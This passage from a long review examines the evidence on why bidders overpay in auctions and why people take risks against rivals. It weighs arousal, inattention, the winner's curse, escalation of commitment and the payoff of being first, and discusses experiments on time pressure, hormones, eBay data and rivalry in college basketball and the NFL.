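In the comparison group, 21 men saw the players' names and photographs. A second group of 19 men also saw university logos and learned that the study was a collaboration between Stanford and its rival, Berkeley. The men who saw the logos overbid more, but the evidence is weak. Van den Bos and colleagues used a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The comparison group was also about four years older on average, and it lost six men who didn't believe the cover story, while the other group lost none for that reason.

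The men did not bid more when more Berkeley students were playing (r = 0.01), which suggests that they were not trying to beat Berkeley students in particular. Van den Bos and colleagues conclude that the logos made status matter more in general.

They also estimated how much each man valued winning beyond the money. In their model, the winner's payoff is his profit plus a bonus for winning, and a loser incurs a penalty for not winning. The researchers inferred both from how bids changed from round to round. The estimated bonus was larger for men who later reported stronger feelings about the social side of the auctions (correlation 0.47), and it was unrelated to their feelings about the money. This separate evidence supports a motive to win, but the experiment did not measure arousal.

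The second study measured hormones and had 23 men in the analysis. Van den Bos and colleagues taught these men the best bidding rule and checked that they understood it, so ignorance of the rule can't explain why they still overbid. Their average κ was 0.36, and they lost almost 10 points each over the session.

Men with more testosterone in their saliva overbid more, but this link was reliable only among men with low levels of cortisol, the main human stress hormone. Twenty-three men are very few for studying how two hormones combine. The researchers also averaged samples from before and after the auctions, so the results describe which men overbid and can't show that bidding changed their hormones. Men with more cortisol did not overbid more (correlation 0.08). This fits poorly with a theory in which bodily activation drives overbidding, although a man's usual cortisol level is weak evidence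 of how he reacts to a contest.

Competing can raise cortisol. *The impact of stress on tournament entry* (Buser, Dreber and Mollerstrom, 2016) reports an experiment in which 104 people, mainly Harvard students, added up two-digit numbers for five minutes at $1 per correct answer. They then repeated the task in groups of four, where the best performer earned $4 per correct answer and the others earned nothing. Cortisol was 3.8 percent above its starting level after the first round, a rise that could be due to chance, and 13.3 percent above it after the tournament.

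Skin conductance was 26 percent above its starting level in the first round and 35 percent above it in the tournament, so most of the increase came from the task itself. The tournament always came second and offered higher but riskier pay, either of which may have added to the stress. Buser and colleagues also cite a study in which the same kind of tournament did not affect cortisol.

Their second experiment tested whether stress makes people more willing to compete. Before choosing between individual pay and a tournament, half of the participants held a hand in ice water for 90 seconds and the other half used warm water. The ice water raised average cortisol to 43 percent above its starting level. The tournament was chosen by 45 percent of the ice-water group and 40 percent of the warm-water group. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59), though there was some evidence of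 an effect among women. A contest might also produce a different kind of stress from cold water.

### Time pressure

The fast clock in Müller's first experiment raised heart rates more than human opponents did. Students' heart rates were 1.034 times their resting rate on the fast clock and 0.986 times on the slow one, a difference of more than three beats per minute for someone with a resting pulse of 70. The fast clock raised heart rates about equally against people and computers but raised bids only against people, so a faster heartbeat was not enough to make students bid more.

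The jar-of-coins experiments left open whether arousal raises bids only when there is somebody to beat. Müller's results suggest that a human opponent may be necessary. Adam, Teubner and Gimpel found a similar pattern in bargaining, where arousal was related to people's decisions to accept or reject an offer only when a human had made it.

Arousal accounted for little of the clock's effect even against people. Müller estimated that the fast clock raised bids by 4.85 points, of which 0.76 points, or 16 percent, was explained by changes in heart rate. In a second analysis, which allowed for stable differences between students, the effect was 4.39 points, and including heart rate reduced it by only 0.29 points, or 7 percent. Unless heart rate is a very poor measure of arousal, most of the effect must have another cause.

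The small remaining part may also reflect the effect of high bids on heart rate, rather than the reverse. A student who is still bidding at 75 points will probably lose money by winning, which could raise their heart rate. The changes over time don't fit the arousal explanation well either, because heart rates fell over the 15 auctions while bids in the fast auctions against people rose. Müller attributes the fall to sitting still, which may be right, but that would make heart rate a less reliable guide to excitement.

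A fast clock might raise bids simply because a student who hesitates for one second stays in for two more points. But students facing computers had the same clock and didn't bid more. In the second experiment, Müller removed this problem by making students click to stay in. The price now rose by five points at a time, either every five seconds or after a wait of at least 25 seconds. Even at this slower pace, prices were slightly higher with the shorter wait, by 1.3 points, or 26 cents.

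Pressure can also come from how fast an opponent responds. *Intensity of bidding drives desire to win and willingness to pay* (Brown, 2018) describes an experiment by Gerald Häubl and Peter Popkowski Leszczyc. Participants thought they were bidding in a live auction across their campus, but a program outbid them at various speeds. Participants it outbid quickly saw the auction as more competitive, wanted more strongly to win, and were willing to pay more, whether they faced one opponent or many. The effect disappeared when participants knew that software set the speed, and time pressure alone did not produce it.

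Quick replies didn't change what participants thought the product was worth or would cost in a shop, so new information about its value doesn't explain their higher bids. They may have taken a quick reply as a sign that the opponent was eager, but a calm bidder should then expect a higher final price and have a reason to give up sooner. The desire to win explains the result better, but the causal chain Brown describes doesn't include bodily arousal.

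Evidence from real auctions is similar but harder to interpret. Müller cites an analysis of a local auction site in which shorter auctions ended at higher prices and had more jump bids, where a bidder raises the price by more than necessary. Time pressure could explain this, but bidders in a short auction also have less time to look for the same item elsewhere.

In Dutch auctions, a faster clock has led to lower prices. *Going, going, gone* (Bennett, Mullard and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Katok and Kwasnica in which the price started at 100 tokens and fell by five tokens every 1, 10 or 30 seconds. Winning bids were higher on the 30-second clock than on the one-second clock. Katok and Kwasnica attribute the difference to impatience. An auction on the 30-second clock could last ten minutes, so participants who bid early could finish and collect their pay sooner. Bidding early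 saved little time on the one-second clock because the auction lasted at most 20 seconds.

The lower prices in fast Dutch auctions are still compatible with an effect of arousal on risk-taking, because waiting is the risky choice in that format. Müller notes that time pressure seems to make bidders wait longer in both formats, which raises final prices in ascending auctions and lowers them in Dutch ones.

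Adam and others ran an experiment on Dutch auctions and took physiological measurements of the participants. According to Bennett and colleagues, more aroused participants waited longer to bid, especially when the price fell fast. But Adam and others also found that the winner's heart slowed briefly about two seconds before the bid, so heart rate in these auctions may reflect preparation to act as well as excitement.

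Bennett and colleagues studied the size of the price steps. Their 66 participants bid in groups of three, using hypothetical money, to stock an imaginary warehouse. The price fell to zero over five seconds, either in 10 large steps or in 100 small ones that looked like a smooth decline. When the amount of stock was fixed, winning bids averaged $54.71 with large steps and $54.97 with small ones. When it varied, they averaged $55.60 with large steps and $55.40 with small ones. The statistical analysis favored no difference in price in either case.

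This is good evidence that the pattern of price changes matters little, at least with imaginary money. The experiment did not test the effect of time pressure, because everyone had the same five seconds. To do that, Bennett and colleagues would have had to vary the length of the auction, as Katok and Kwasnica did.

### Audiences

Onlookers are the least tested of the three triggers. None of the experiments above compared bidding with and without spectators who were not competing. The case for including onlookers in the model rests mainly on research into social facilitation, which Bennett and colleagues trace to the psychologist Robert Zajonc. That research is about how well people perform tasks rather than how much they bid.

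The closest evidence on audiences comes from the lottery experiment by Bault and colleagues, in which participants could see another player who did not affect their earnings. Teubner and colleagues report that wins and losses produced stronger emotions in that experiment when participants could see the other player than when they played alone. But the other player was also choosing lotteries, so participants could compare themselves with that player, as they could not with a silent spectator. Seeing the other player also increased or decreased participants' risk-taking, depending on how much risk that player took.

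Auction websites make bidders visible to each other. Müller cites a study in which bidders placed more bids in the last moments when the page showed how many others were active and their account names. He used avatars for a similar purpose. In both cases the people shown were opponents, so the results can't separate the effect of being seen from the effect of having somebody to beat. Van den Bos and colleagues showed every winner's picture to all the players in both groups, so their experiment can't separate these effects either.

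Being judged by others is stressful, and stress may not raise everyone's bids. Buser and colleagues cite an experiment in which a stressful social situation made less anxious people overconfident and more anxious people underconfident. If an audience has the same effect, less anxious bidders may bid higher and more anxious ones may stop sooner. The average bid could then stay the same even though the audience affected nearly everyone.

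Spectators can also change bids without exciting the bidders. A collector who has told her friends she will get a painting may calmly decide to keep bidding because stopping would be embarrassing. To separate embarrassment from arousal, an experimenter could hold the same auction with and without spectators, measure the bidders' arousal, and hide some bidders' identities from the spectators. If bidders bid more in front of spectators only when the spectators knew who they were, reputation would be a better explanation than arousal.

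The table gives the best evidence for each trigger. The effects come from Müller's experiments, where a point was worth 20 cents.

| Trigger | Best evidence | Size of effect | Contrary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Müller: people compared with computers | On a fast clock, bids 4.2 points (6 percent) higher against people | On a slow clock, bids 1.6 points lower against people; in Teubner and colleagues, higher arousal went with lower bids |
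| Time pressure | Müller: price steps every half-second compared with every five seconds | Against people, bids 4.6 points (7 percent) higher on the fast clock | No increase against computers; lower prices on a fast clock in the Dutch auctions that Bennett and colleagues describe |
| Audience | No direct test; the closest is Müller's comparison with and without avatars | Prices 0.8 points (0.6 percent) higher with avatars, which represented opponents | Social stress lowered the confidence of anxious people in an experiment that Buser and colleagues cite |

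## Explanations of overbidding that do not need arousal

In *Bidding fever in eBay auctions of Amazon.com gift certificates*, Jones (2011) found that 41.1 percent of these auctions ended above face value and attributed the overpayment to bidding fever. Adam and colleagues count his result as evidence that auction fever exists, but acknowledge that other researchers dispute it.

Podwol and Schneider doubt that fever explains the overbidding, because most winners of these auctions bought almost nothing except gift cards, often dozens a month, and regularly paid more than face value. Someone who gets carried away and pays $52 for a $50 certificate can see the mistake at once and should soon stop making it. Internet forums suggest other reasons for paying extra. Some credit cards refunded part of the price, and eBay and PayPal coupons could be worth 10 percent or more. A buyer with a 5 percent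 coupon who bids $51 spends only $48.45. Amazon didn't accept PayPal, so buying a certificate with PayPal also let people without a credit card shop there.

Podwol and Schneider add that 85 percent of the purchases cost less than $1 above face value, so even small benefits could explain most of them. But if this figure includes the certificates that sold at or below face value, about 15 percent of all the auctions still ended at least $1 above it, which would be more than a third of the overpriced ones. Forum posts also can't show how many buyers had such reasons. A seller could find out more by offering the same certificates at a fixed price of $51. People with coupons would still buy them, while people who overpay only because an auction excites them would not.

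### Bidders who overlook a cheaper offer

Lee and Malmendier think inattention explains overbidding better than bidding fever does. In the Cashflow 101 auctions they studied, 42 percent ended above the fixed price, but only 17 percent of bidders ever bid that much. This is possible because the second-highest bid sets the price on eBay, so two people who bid more than the fixed price are enough to push an auction above it.

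Suppose each auction has eight bidders, roughly the average in these data, and each bidder has a 17 percent chance of being someone who bids above the fixed price. The chance that at least two of them do so is

1 − 0.83⁸ − 8 × 0.17 × 0.83⁷ ≈ 0.41.

The close match with 42 percent is partly luck, since the 17 percent is the share of people who overbid in any of the auctions. But the calculation shows how strongly auctions magnify the mistakes of a minority. If 5 percent of bidders overbid, about 6 percent of auctions end too high, and if 34 percent overbid, about 82 percent of auctions do. The result is the same whether the two highest bidders overbid because they are excited or because they are forgetful, so we can't infer the cause of overbidding from a high rate of overpriced auctions, and we can infer little about the typical bidder.

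Lee and Malmendier tested for inattention using the layout of eBay's search results, which listed auctions and fixed-price offers together. They reconstructed which listings were available at the time of each bid. With each additional row between an auction and the nearest fixed-price offer, the odds that the auction received a bid were about 1.18 times as high. When the auction price was already just above the fixed price, one more row multiplied the odds by between 1.4 and 2. Excitement probably would not depend on the number of rows between two listings, so this is good evidence that some bidders overlooked the cheaper offer.

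But that evidence covers only a small part of the overbidding. Among auctions priced just above the fixed price, the layout affected only people's first bids. In the 2007 version of the paper, Lee and Malmendier report that 89.9 percent of bids above the fixed price came from people who had earlier bid below it in the same auction. They suggest that these bidders knew about the fixed price at first and later forgot it. When somebody outbid them, eBay sent a message with a link for raising the bid but no link back to the other offers. Forgetting is plausible, but auction fever would also lead people to bid below the fixed price at first and exceed it after being outbid. eBay could test which explanation is right by including the current fixed price in the message. Bidders who had forgotten it would then stop, while those who mainly wanted to beat their opponent would be more likely to continue.

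Some bidders may never have seen the fixed price because their search didn't return it, as with the "Casino Royale" DVDs. In Podwol and Schneider's data on new DVDs, 23 percent of auctions ended above the cheapest fixed price. The rate was 35 percent when only the auction's title contained the word "new", and 16 percent when only the fixed-price title did. In the first case, a bidder who searched for "new" would have found the auction but missed the fixed-price listing.

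Podwol and Schneider found the coding errors in the broader data set that Lee and Malmendier had used to show that overbidding was not limited to one board game. In 99 auctions, the fixed price was for a different item. One electric razor, for example, sold for $79.50 and counted as overpriced because it was compared with a $17.75 replacement part for a razor. Without these mismatches, auction prices were on average 0.7 percent above the fixed price instead of 4.7 percent. Excluding one book, *The Secret*, they were 3.8 percent below it.

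These corrections weaken the claim that overbidding is common across products, but they don't affect the 42 percent figure, which comes from the Cashflow auctions. Podwol and Schneider object to that figure because some bidders' searches may have turned up only the auctions. Neither of the fixed-price listings had the word "game" in its title, and both spelled "Cashflow" as one word. Podwol and Schneider couldn't test the objection directly because the data didn't include the auctions' titles.

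The average Cashflow price is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Without shipping, it was only 28 cents above the fixed price, which could easily be due to chance. With shipping, which usually cost more in the auctions, the difference was $2.69 and statistically significant. Some bidders may therefore have overpaid because they ignored shipping costs.

In 2016, Schneider argued in *The Bidder's Curse: Comment* that the overbidding was consistent with ordinary behavior once search costs are considered. Malmendier answered the same year in *The Bidder's Curse: Reply* that Schneider's analysis confirmed the main findings, but she conceded that neither side's data could show how much of the overbidding was due to search costs and how much to psychological bias. Neither explanation requires arousal, though Lee and Malmendier did not rule out that some bidders also enjoyed winning.

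### The winner's curse

Bidders can also overpay when there is no cheaper offer to overlook. Suppose an item is worth €100 to everyone, but nobody knows this. Five bidders make independent estimates, each equally likely to fall anywhere between €80 and €120. The estimates are right on average, but the expected value of the highest one is

80 + 40 × 5/6 ≈ €113.

If all five bid their estimates in a first-price auction, the winner loses about €13 on average. The average loss is about €7 with two bidders and about €16 with ten. To avoid this loss, bidders have to recognize that winning would mean everyone else's estimate was lower, and reduce their bids accordingly.

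Teachers can easily demonstrate the winner's curse by auctioning a jar of coins to their class, because the average bid will probably be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it (Thaler, 1988). The winner's curse can explain why the winners lost money in Adam and colleagues' essay experiment, but not why students who chose to write the essay bid more than those who had no choice, since both groups had the same jar and the same number of opponents.

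People make a similar mistake when no one is bidding against them. In a well-known exercise, a buyer makes an offer for a company whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The company is worth 50 percent more to the buyer, but only the owner knows its value. If the buyer offers 60, the owner accepts only if the company is worth 60 or less to him. The companies sold at that price are worth 30 on average to the owner and 45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses an average of 15. Every offer above zero loses money on average, even though the company is worth more to the buyer than to the owner.

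*The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009) reports an experiment with a simplified version of this game, in which participants chose with no other player to outguess. They still made the mistake. This suggests that people make it because they fail to think through what an accepted offer would reveal, which can happen even when they are calm.

The winner's curse requires uncertainty about an item's value, so it disappears if everyone learns that the item is worth exactly €100. Aroused bidders who want to win might still bid €105. Teaching people about the curse is a less complete test than removing the uncertainty, but the men whom van den Bos and colleagues taught still overbid. The curse also can't explain why bidders paid more than the fixed price for Cashflow 101, because buying at the lower price was better whatever they believed the game was worth.

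### Escalation of commitment and the dollar auction

Escalation of commitment means continuing a losing course because of what one has already spent on it. The economist Martin Shubik described a standard demonstration, the dollar auction, in 1971. The $20 bill in Ku's example sold for $2,000 in an updated version run by Keith Murnighan, in which the runner-up also had to pay.

For a long time, each new bid in such an auction can look sensible. Suppose you have bid *b* dollars and your opponent is ahead of you by one step of *s* dollars. If you quit, you lose *b*. To take the lead, you have to bid *b* + 2*s*. If the chance that your opponent then gives up is *p*, and you intend to quit if they don't, one more bid changes your expected result by

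20*p* − 2*s*.

With steps of $1, another bid is worthwhile whenever you think the chance that your opponent will quit is above 10 percent. You owe what you have already bid whether or not you continue, so the threshold is the same at $500 as at $19. Your opponent can reason in the same way. You may then both lose far more than $20 through a series of defensible decisions, without being excited or caring about the money already spent.

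This calculation can't justify the later bids, when the steps were larger. With steps of $5, another bid makes financial sense only if the opponent is more likely than not to quit. With steps of $10 or more, it can't improve the expected result. The students went on bidding well past that point. They may have found it unbearable to walk away with nothing after bidding so much, which would be escalation of commitment, or they may have been too excited to think.

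What the two students said afterwards suggests excitement and a desire to win. The winner said that "my ego took over and my competitive juices began to flow". The loser remembered "not thinking clearly" under stress and caring more about "winning" and "not giving up" than about the consequences. In these quotes, neither student mentions wanting to justify earlier bids. But both had just lost almost $2,000 in front of their class, and it is less embarrassing to admit getting carried away than to admit miscalculating. Murnighan also helped propose the competitive arousal model, so he had a reason to find these statements interesting. The statements fit the model well but are weak evidence for it.

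Larger data sets give little support to escalation in ordinary online auctions. Lee and Malmendier found no sign that people who had taken part longer were more likely to overbid. Winners who overpaid had entered an average of 1.27 days before the auction ended, compared with 1.52 days for other winners, and had spent slightly less time in the lead. The cow auctions gave escalation some support, but the researchers there knew the bidders' own limits, which were not known on eBay.

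Podwol and Schneider tested escalation by selling 420 DVDs on eBay in pairs of simultaneous auctions that were identical except for the starting price. One auction in each pair started at $0.99 and the other at $6.85 on average. By the time the $0.99 auction reached the other's starting price, it had typically attracted 4.8 bidders and 7.6 bids. If time and effort spent bidding make people bid more, the $0.99 auctions should have ended at higher prices. Among pairs in which both auctions passed the higher starting price, the $0.99 auctions ended 49 cents lower.

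The result also counts against the idea that a crowd of bidders pushes up prices by creating excitement. But Podwol and Schneider point out that it doesn't test the competitive arousal model, which does not predict more overbidding as the number of bidders rises beyond two. It is also a mild test of escalation, because a losing bidder on eBay has wasted only a few minutes, while the loser of a dollar auction has to pay their last bid.

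A break in the bidding would help distinguish escalation from arousal. If the auctioneer stopped a dollar auction at $200 and resumed it the next day, the bidders' heart rates would have returned to normal, but each would still owe the same amount. Bidders who were merely excited should quit after the break, and bidders who couldn't accept the loss should continue.

### Pleasure in winning and fear of losing

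A bidder may knowingly pay extra because winning feels good. In Lee and Malmendier's model, she adds the value of that pleasure to the most she would otherwise bid. If a game is available at a fixed price of $130 and beating the other bidders is worth $10 to her, she will bid up to $140. The same model can describe bidding fever, except that she values winning at an extra $10 only during the auction. Afterwards, she realizes that buying the game at the fixed price would have been just as good.

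Regret could therefore help distinguish bidders who enjoy winning from those caught up in auction fever. Lee and Malmendier surveyed 216 people who had bought something on eBay, and 42 percent said they had sometimes paid more than they originally planned. About half of these later regretted it. The others may have enjoyed winning enough to be satisfied, or may just have liked what they bought. The answers don't show whether respondents were excited when they bid.

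Lee and Malmendier argue that the pleasure of winning explains the Cashflow prices poorly. They simulated bidders who valued winning at up to $10, so no simulated price could exceed the fixed price by more than $10, but 16 percent of the real auctions exceeded it by more than $20. They chose the $10 limit themselves, and a higher limit could produce such prices. However, at least two people in each of those auctions would then have to value winning a board game auction at more than $20.

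People may also overbid because they fear losing. Delgado, Schotter, Ozbay and Phelps (2008), in *Understanding Overbidding*, scanned people's brains while they took part in auctions and lotteries. Activity in the striatum, a region that responds to rewards, dropped more when participants lost an auction than when they lost a lottery, and those with a larger drop tended to overbid more. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some participants a bonus before the auction and took it back unless they won, while others would receive the same bonus only after winning. The money at stake was identical, but the participants who could lose the bonus bid more. Lee and Malmendier cite this work as evidence for "fear of losing" over "joy of winning".

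The bonus experiment is the more convincing of the two because the researchers themselves changed how participants saw the outcome. It resembles the framing test that Ku had planned. Fear can itself be arousing, so fear of losing isn't necessarily an alternative to arousal. But the explanation also works for a calm person who gives more weight to losses than to gains. To find out whether arousal matters, researchers would have to measure it in both groups and check whether bids still differ among equally calm participants.

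Competing for an item may make people like it more. Toelch, Jubera-Garcia and colleagues (2014), in *Competition strength influences individual preferences in an auction game*, had 42 people bid in pairs for five small items, such as a candle and a box of chocolates, that had cost between €4.50 and €5 each. In each of 200 rounds, a participant divided 100 points between a bid for one item and a lottery ticket. Every point in the lottery added one percentage point to the chance of winning €7, and bidders forfeited the points they bid, even if they lost. One round, chosen at random, determined what each participant received.

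Participants ranked the items before and after the game, and two-thirds of them changed their ranking. They were more likely to move an item up if they had raised their bids for it during the game, and more likely to move it down if they had won it often and cheaply. The opponent's bids gave no real information about the item, because the researchers had secretly matched the items by rank, so one person might be bidding for a candle while the opponent was bidding for pens. The participants didn't know this and may have taken the opponent's high bids as a sign that the item was good.

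No comparison group ranked the items twice without bidding, so some of the changes may have happened anyway. People who came to like an item more for other reasons would also have raised their bids for it, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Competition didn't generally push bids up. When participants bid for an item they ranked at least as high as the opponent ranked theirs, they lowered their bids by roughly 8 points over the session. A few said they had bid for fun or that it became "more about winning", but most described bidding according to what the items were worth to them.

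A real change in preference should outlast the contest. If a bidder still wants the candle a week later and would pay the higher price for it in a shop, she didn't overbid, judged by her new preferences. If she loses interest as soon as her opponent leaves, arousal or a desire to win is the better explanation.

### The payoff of being first

In some contests, hurrying and taking risks make sense because whoever acts before the competitor gains a real advantage, such as customers, credit or investment. Someone who hurries for this reason may look as frantic as an overexcited bidder and still be making a careful decision.

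Consider a scientist whose paper would be worth 100 units to her career if she published it today and 110 if she spent another month improving it. Without competitors, she should wait. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a rival will publish the same result during that month, which would cut the value of the improved paper to 55. The expected value of waiting is

0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 55 = 99.

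The scientist should publish the weaker paper today. In this example, waiting isn't worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 18 percent. She doesn't have to dislike her rival or even know who the rival is.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied such races among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how finely the data resolve its details. They estimated how much scientific interest each structure was likely to attract. Structures with more potential attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

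Important proteins might be harder to study, which could also lower the quality of their structures. Hill and Stein therefore looked at scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. Among them, the links between a structure's potential, speed and quality were weaker. Difficulty alone can't easily explain this, so the reward for publishing first probably causes much of the haste.

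The comparison doesn't completely rule out competitive emotions, because scientists who have little to gain from being first may also care less about beating a rival. But these projects involve decisions spread over months, which a racing heart explains poorly, even if it could explain a bid made in five seconds. A desire to win could still last for months.

By the standard used here, a scientist who rushes for this reason isn't taking an excessive risk. She would make the same choice without a rival if an impersonal event, such as a grant expiring, threatened the same loss with the same probability. Science as a whole can still suffer, because other researchers have to work with the poorer structures or redo them. So harmful haste doesn't by itself show that the people involved have lost their judgment.

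### Predictions when the payoffs stay the same

To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change the contest without changing what people can gain or lose. In an auction, a computer program can replace the opponent and make the same bids. In a race, a random event can take away the prize as often as a rival would have. The experimenter can remove the deadline by letting people think for as long as they want, while keeping any reward for being first, and can remove the audience by making sure that only the competitors learn what each of them did.

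Müller's ascending auctions come closest to such a test. Students on a fast clock bid more against people than against programs. Inattention, the winner's curse and the monetary payoff can't easily explain this difference, because they were the same against both kinds of opponent. A simple pleasure in beating people could explain it, but that pleasure should also have raised bids on the slow clock, where students bid no more against people than against programs.

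The table shows how overbidding, or haste in a race, should change under each explanation when one feature is removed and everything else stays the same.

| Explanation | Without the opponent | Without the deadline | Without the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive arousal | Decreases | Decreases | Decreases |
| Inattention or costly search | No change | May decrease, because people have time to look for other offers | No change |
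| Winner's curse | No change, as long as the item's value remains equally uncertain | Little change, unless people use the time to work out the mistake | No change |
| Escalation of commitment | Little change, because the time or money is already spent | No direct change | May decrease, because quitting is less embarrassing |
| Pleasure in winning | Decreases if the pleasure comes from beating a person | No change | Decreases if the pleasure comes from being seen to win |
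| Fear of losing | No change if people fear losing the prize; decreases if they fear losing to a person | No change | Decreases if people fear being seen to lose |
| Greater liking for the item | Decreases if people like it more because someone else wants it | No change | No change |
| Payoff of being first | No change | No change | No change |

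## How rivalry with a known opponent changes risk-taking

Bidders in the laboratory auctions mostly faced strangers, while athletes, scientists and executives often face the same opponents for years. That history may change how much they are willing to risk. Auction researchers often use "rivalry" to mean little more than the presence of other bidders, but psychologists who study long-standing opponents use the word more narrowly.

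### Rivalry as a relationship

*The Psychology of Rivalry* (Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, 2010) defines rivalry as a subjective relationship with a particular opponent that raises the psychological stakes of a contest, regardless of what there is to win. Competition only requires that one side's success comes at the other's expense, so two companies that bid for the same contract without knowing about each other are competitors but can't be rivals. *Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the tennis players Pete Sampras and Andre Agassi, who still competed fiercely in charity matches, with almost nothing at stake, long after their last serious contest.

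Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw studied American college basketball to find out what causes rivalry. Student sportswriters rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly their university's team felt rivalry toward every other team in its conference. The analysis covered 71 teams. Players and coaches at 11 universities also gave ratings, which agreed closely with the sportswriters' (correlation 0.89).

Relationships between specific pairs of teams accounted for 50.4 percent of the variation in rivalry ratings. Differences in how much rivalry teams provoked accounted for 26.2 percent, and differences in how much they felt for only 4.6 percent. The rest was disagreement among the raters. Oregon State, for example, gave its rivalry with the University of Oregon the maximum rating of 10, but its average rating for all opponents was 5.5, and Oregon received an average of 5.25 from the teams it played. Those averages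 would predict a rating of 5 or 6, so most of the excess must come from the relationship between the two teams.

Rivalry was stronger between teams that were close together. The pair-specific rating was 0.38 points lower for each additional 100 miles between their arenas and 2.42 points higher if they were in the same state. Teams also felt more rivalry if they had similar records of success, had played each other often, and had each won about half of their games against the other. The record over the teams' whole history predicted rivalry better than the last three seasons did.

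Some of these patterns may reflect real stakes, since neighboring universities compete for the same fans and players. Conferences may also schedule more games between teams that are already rivals. The importance of old results is harder to explain this way, because a close game decades ago doesn't change the stakes of the next one.

Rivalry was mostly mutual, but it can be one-sided. Oregon State rated its rivalry with Arizona, a more successful team, at 8, while Arizona rated its rivalry with Oregon State at 1.75. The head of a small company may therefore be obsessed with a larger competitor that hardly notices the company.

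Teams also seemed to try harder against rivals. Across 563 games, teams blocked more shots and scored slightly fewer points per possession when the rivalry was stronger. Good defense is a more likely explanation for the lower scoring than nervous shooting, because players were about as accurate as usual on free throws, which nobody defends. This is weak evidence against the idea that arousal from rivalry harms performance, although a well-practiced throw is very different from a decision about how much to risk.

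### Dislike, dishonesty and former colleagues

People often dislike their rivals, so dislike might explain what looks like an effect of rivalry. Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues tested this with students at Ohio State University. They paired each student with a fictitious partner, said to be from the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, or from Berkeley or Virginia. One of two options would pay the partner 80 cents and the student 40, and the other would do the reverse. Only the student knew which was which, and the student advised the partner, truthfully or not, which to choose. The students had heard that about 80 percent of people follow such advice, so lying raised their expected pay from 48 to 72 cents.

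Half of the students with a partner from Michigan lied (12 of 24), compared with 12 percent of the others (5 of 41). The difference remained significant (p = 0.040) after the researchers controlled for the students' dislike of the other university and its people, how much they thought was at stake between the universities, and the other university's status. Dislike had no detectable effect. The result suggests that rivalry involves more than dislike, although with such small groups the true difference could be much smaller.

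In another experiment by the same researchers, participants played a car dealer selling used equipment to a competitor. They already had a $25,000 offer from someone else and had to decide what to tell the competitor about it. If the competitor was an evenly matched opponent of 20 years, 56 percent misled him, compared with 33 percent if he had only recently opened his business. This was mainly because participants facing the old rival exaggerated vaguely more often, for example by mentioning a "very strong offer". The two groups gave false figures about as often. But the instructions told the first group that they felt "a good deal of rivalry", so some of them may have been playing the part.

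These lies carried little risk, because the partner or competitor had no way of finding out. Professional soccer is a better test of whether people also break rules against rivals when they may be punished. In 2,788 matches in Italy's top league, referees gave an average of 6.03 yellow cards per match when both teams came from the same city and 4.25 otherwise. The averages for red cards, which remove a player from the match, were 0.50 and 0.33. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for attendance, the teams' closeness in the standings and how strict the referee usually was. Referees may still be quicker to punish players in a heated local match, so some of the extra cards may not reflect worse behavior.

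Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues explain the dishonesty without appealing to arousal. They argue that people's self-worth and status depend more on the result when they face a rival, so they concentrate on winning and care less about how they do it. A person could reason this way calmly. The researchers also suggest that reading a news article about a rival company may be enough to produce a "win at all costs" mindset. If so, rivalry could affect decisions even without a deadline or a direct contest.

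Opponents who used to work together are a special case. When the banker John Thain moved from Goldman Sachs to run its competitor Merrill Lynch, he said "I love Goldman Sachs and I love the people" but predicted that Merrill would be "a great competitor". Grohsjean, Kober and Zucchini (2016), in *Coming Back to Edmonton*, found a similar mixture among professional ice hockey players in the 2011/12 season. Players competed harder against a former team than against other teams, but less intensely against former teammates than against other opponents.

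Grohsjean and colleagues think that players feel torn between two teams and resolve the conflict by competing harder against the old one, whereas staying fond of old teammates doesn't harm the new team. A grudge would be a simpler explanation for the extra effort. Players whose old team had laid them off did compete especially hard against it, but the differences between players who left for different reasons were not statistically significant. The extra effort was greater the longer a player had been with the old team, and faded with time after he left.

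It is therefore hard to predict how a shared past affects company heads who were once colleagues, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The one who left may compete harder against the old company but more gently against the person who runs it. The hockey study also measured how hard players competed, not how much risk they took.

### Risky plays in professional football

*Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) directly tested whether rivalry increases risk-taking. The researchers saw reasons to expect either result. Rivalry might make people focus on what they could gain, but it might also threaten their self-esteem, and people who feel threatened often fall back on familiar, cautious strategies.

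Their first study covered all 2,048 regular-season games in the National Football League (NFL) from 2002 to 2010. After a touchdown, a team can kick the ball for one extra point or try to carry or pass it into the end zone for two. Kicks succeeded 98.56 percent of the time, for an average of 0.99 points, and two-point attempts succeeded 45.68 percent of the time, for an average of 0.91 points. A two-point attempt is thus much riskier than a kick but worth nearly as much on average.

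The other decision comes on fourth down, a team's last chance to complete the ten yards it needs to keep the ball. The team usually kicks, either to score three points or to make the opponent start farther from scoring. It can also "go for it" by trying to gain the missing yards, but if it fails, the opponent takes over where the play ended.

To and colleagues measured rivalry using an expert list of the ten greatest NFL rivalries, the number of web pages about each pair of teams, and votes by knowledgeable fans. They controlled for the score, time left, team rankings, field position and other factors. The table shows the estimated rates for pairs on the expert list and for all other pairs.

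| Decision | Against rivals | Against other teams | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point attempt after a touchdown | 6.67% | 4.86% | 37% |
| Going for it on fourth down | 12.96% | 12.10% | 7% |

NYU Stern's press release *Rivalry Increases Risk-taking and Physiological Stress* put the increase in risk-taking on fourth down at 17 percent, but the rates in the table imply 7 percent.

Both effects are small in absolute terms. Only about 5 percent of the decisions came from games between teams on the list, so the differences amount to roughly 10 extra two-point attempts and 15 extra fourth-down attempts in nine seasons.

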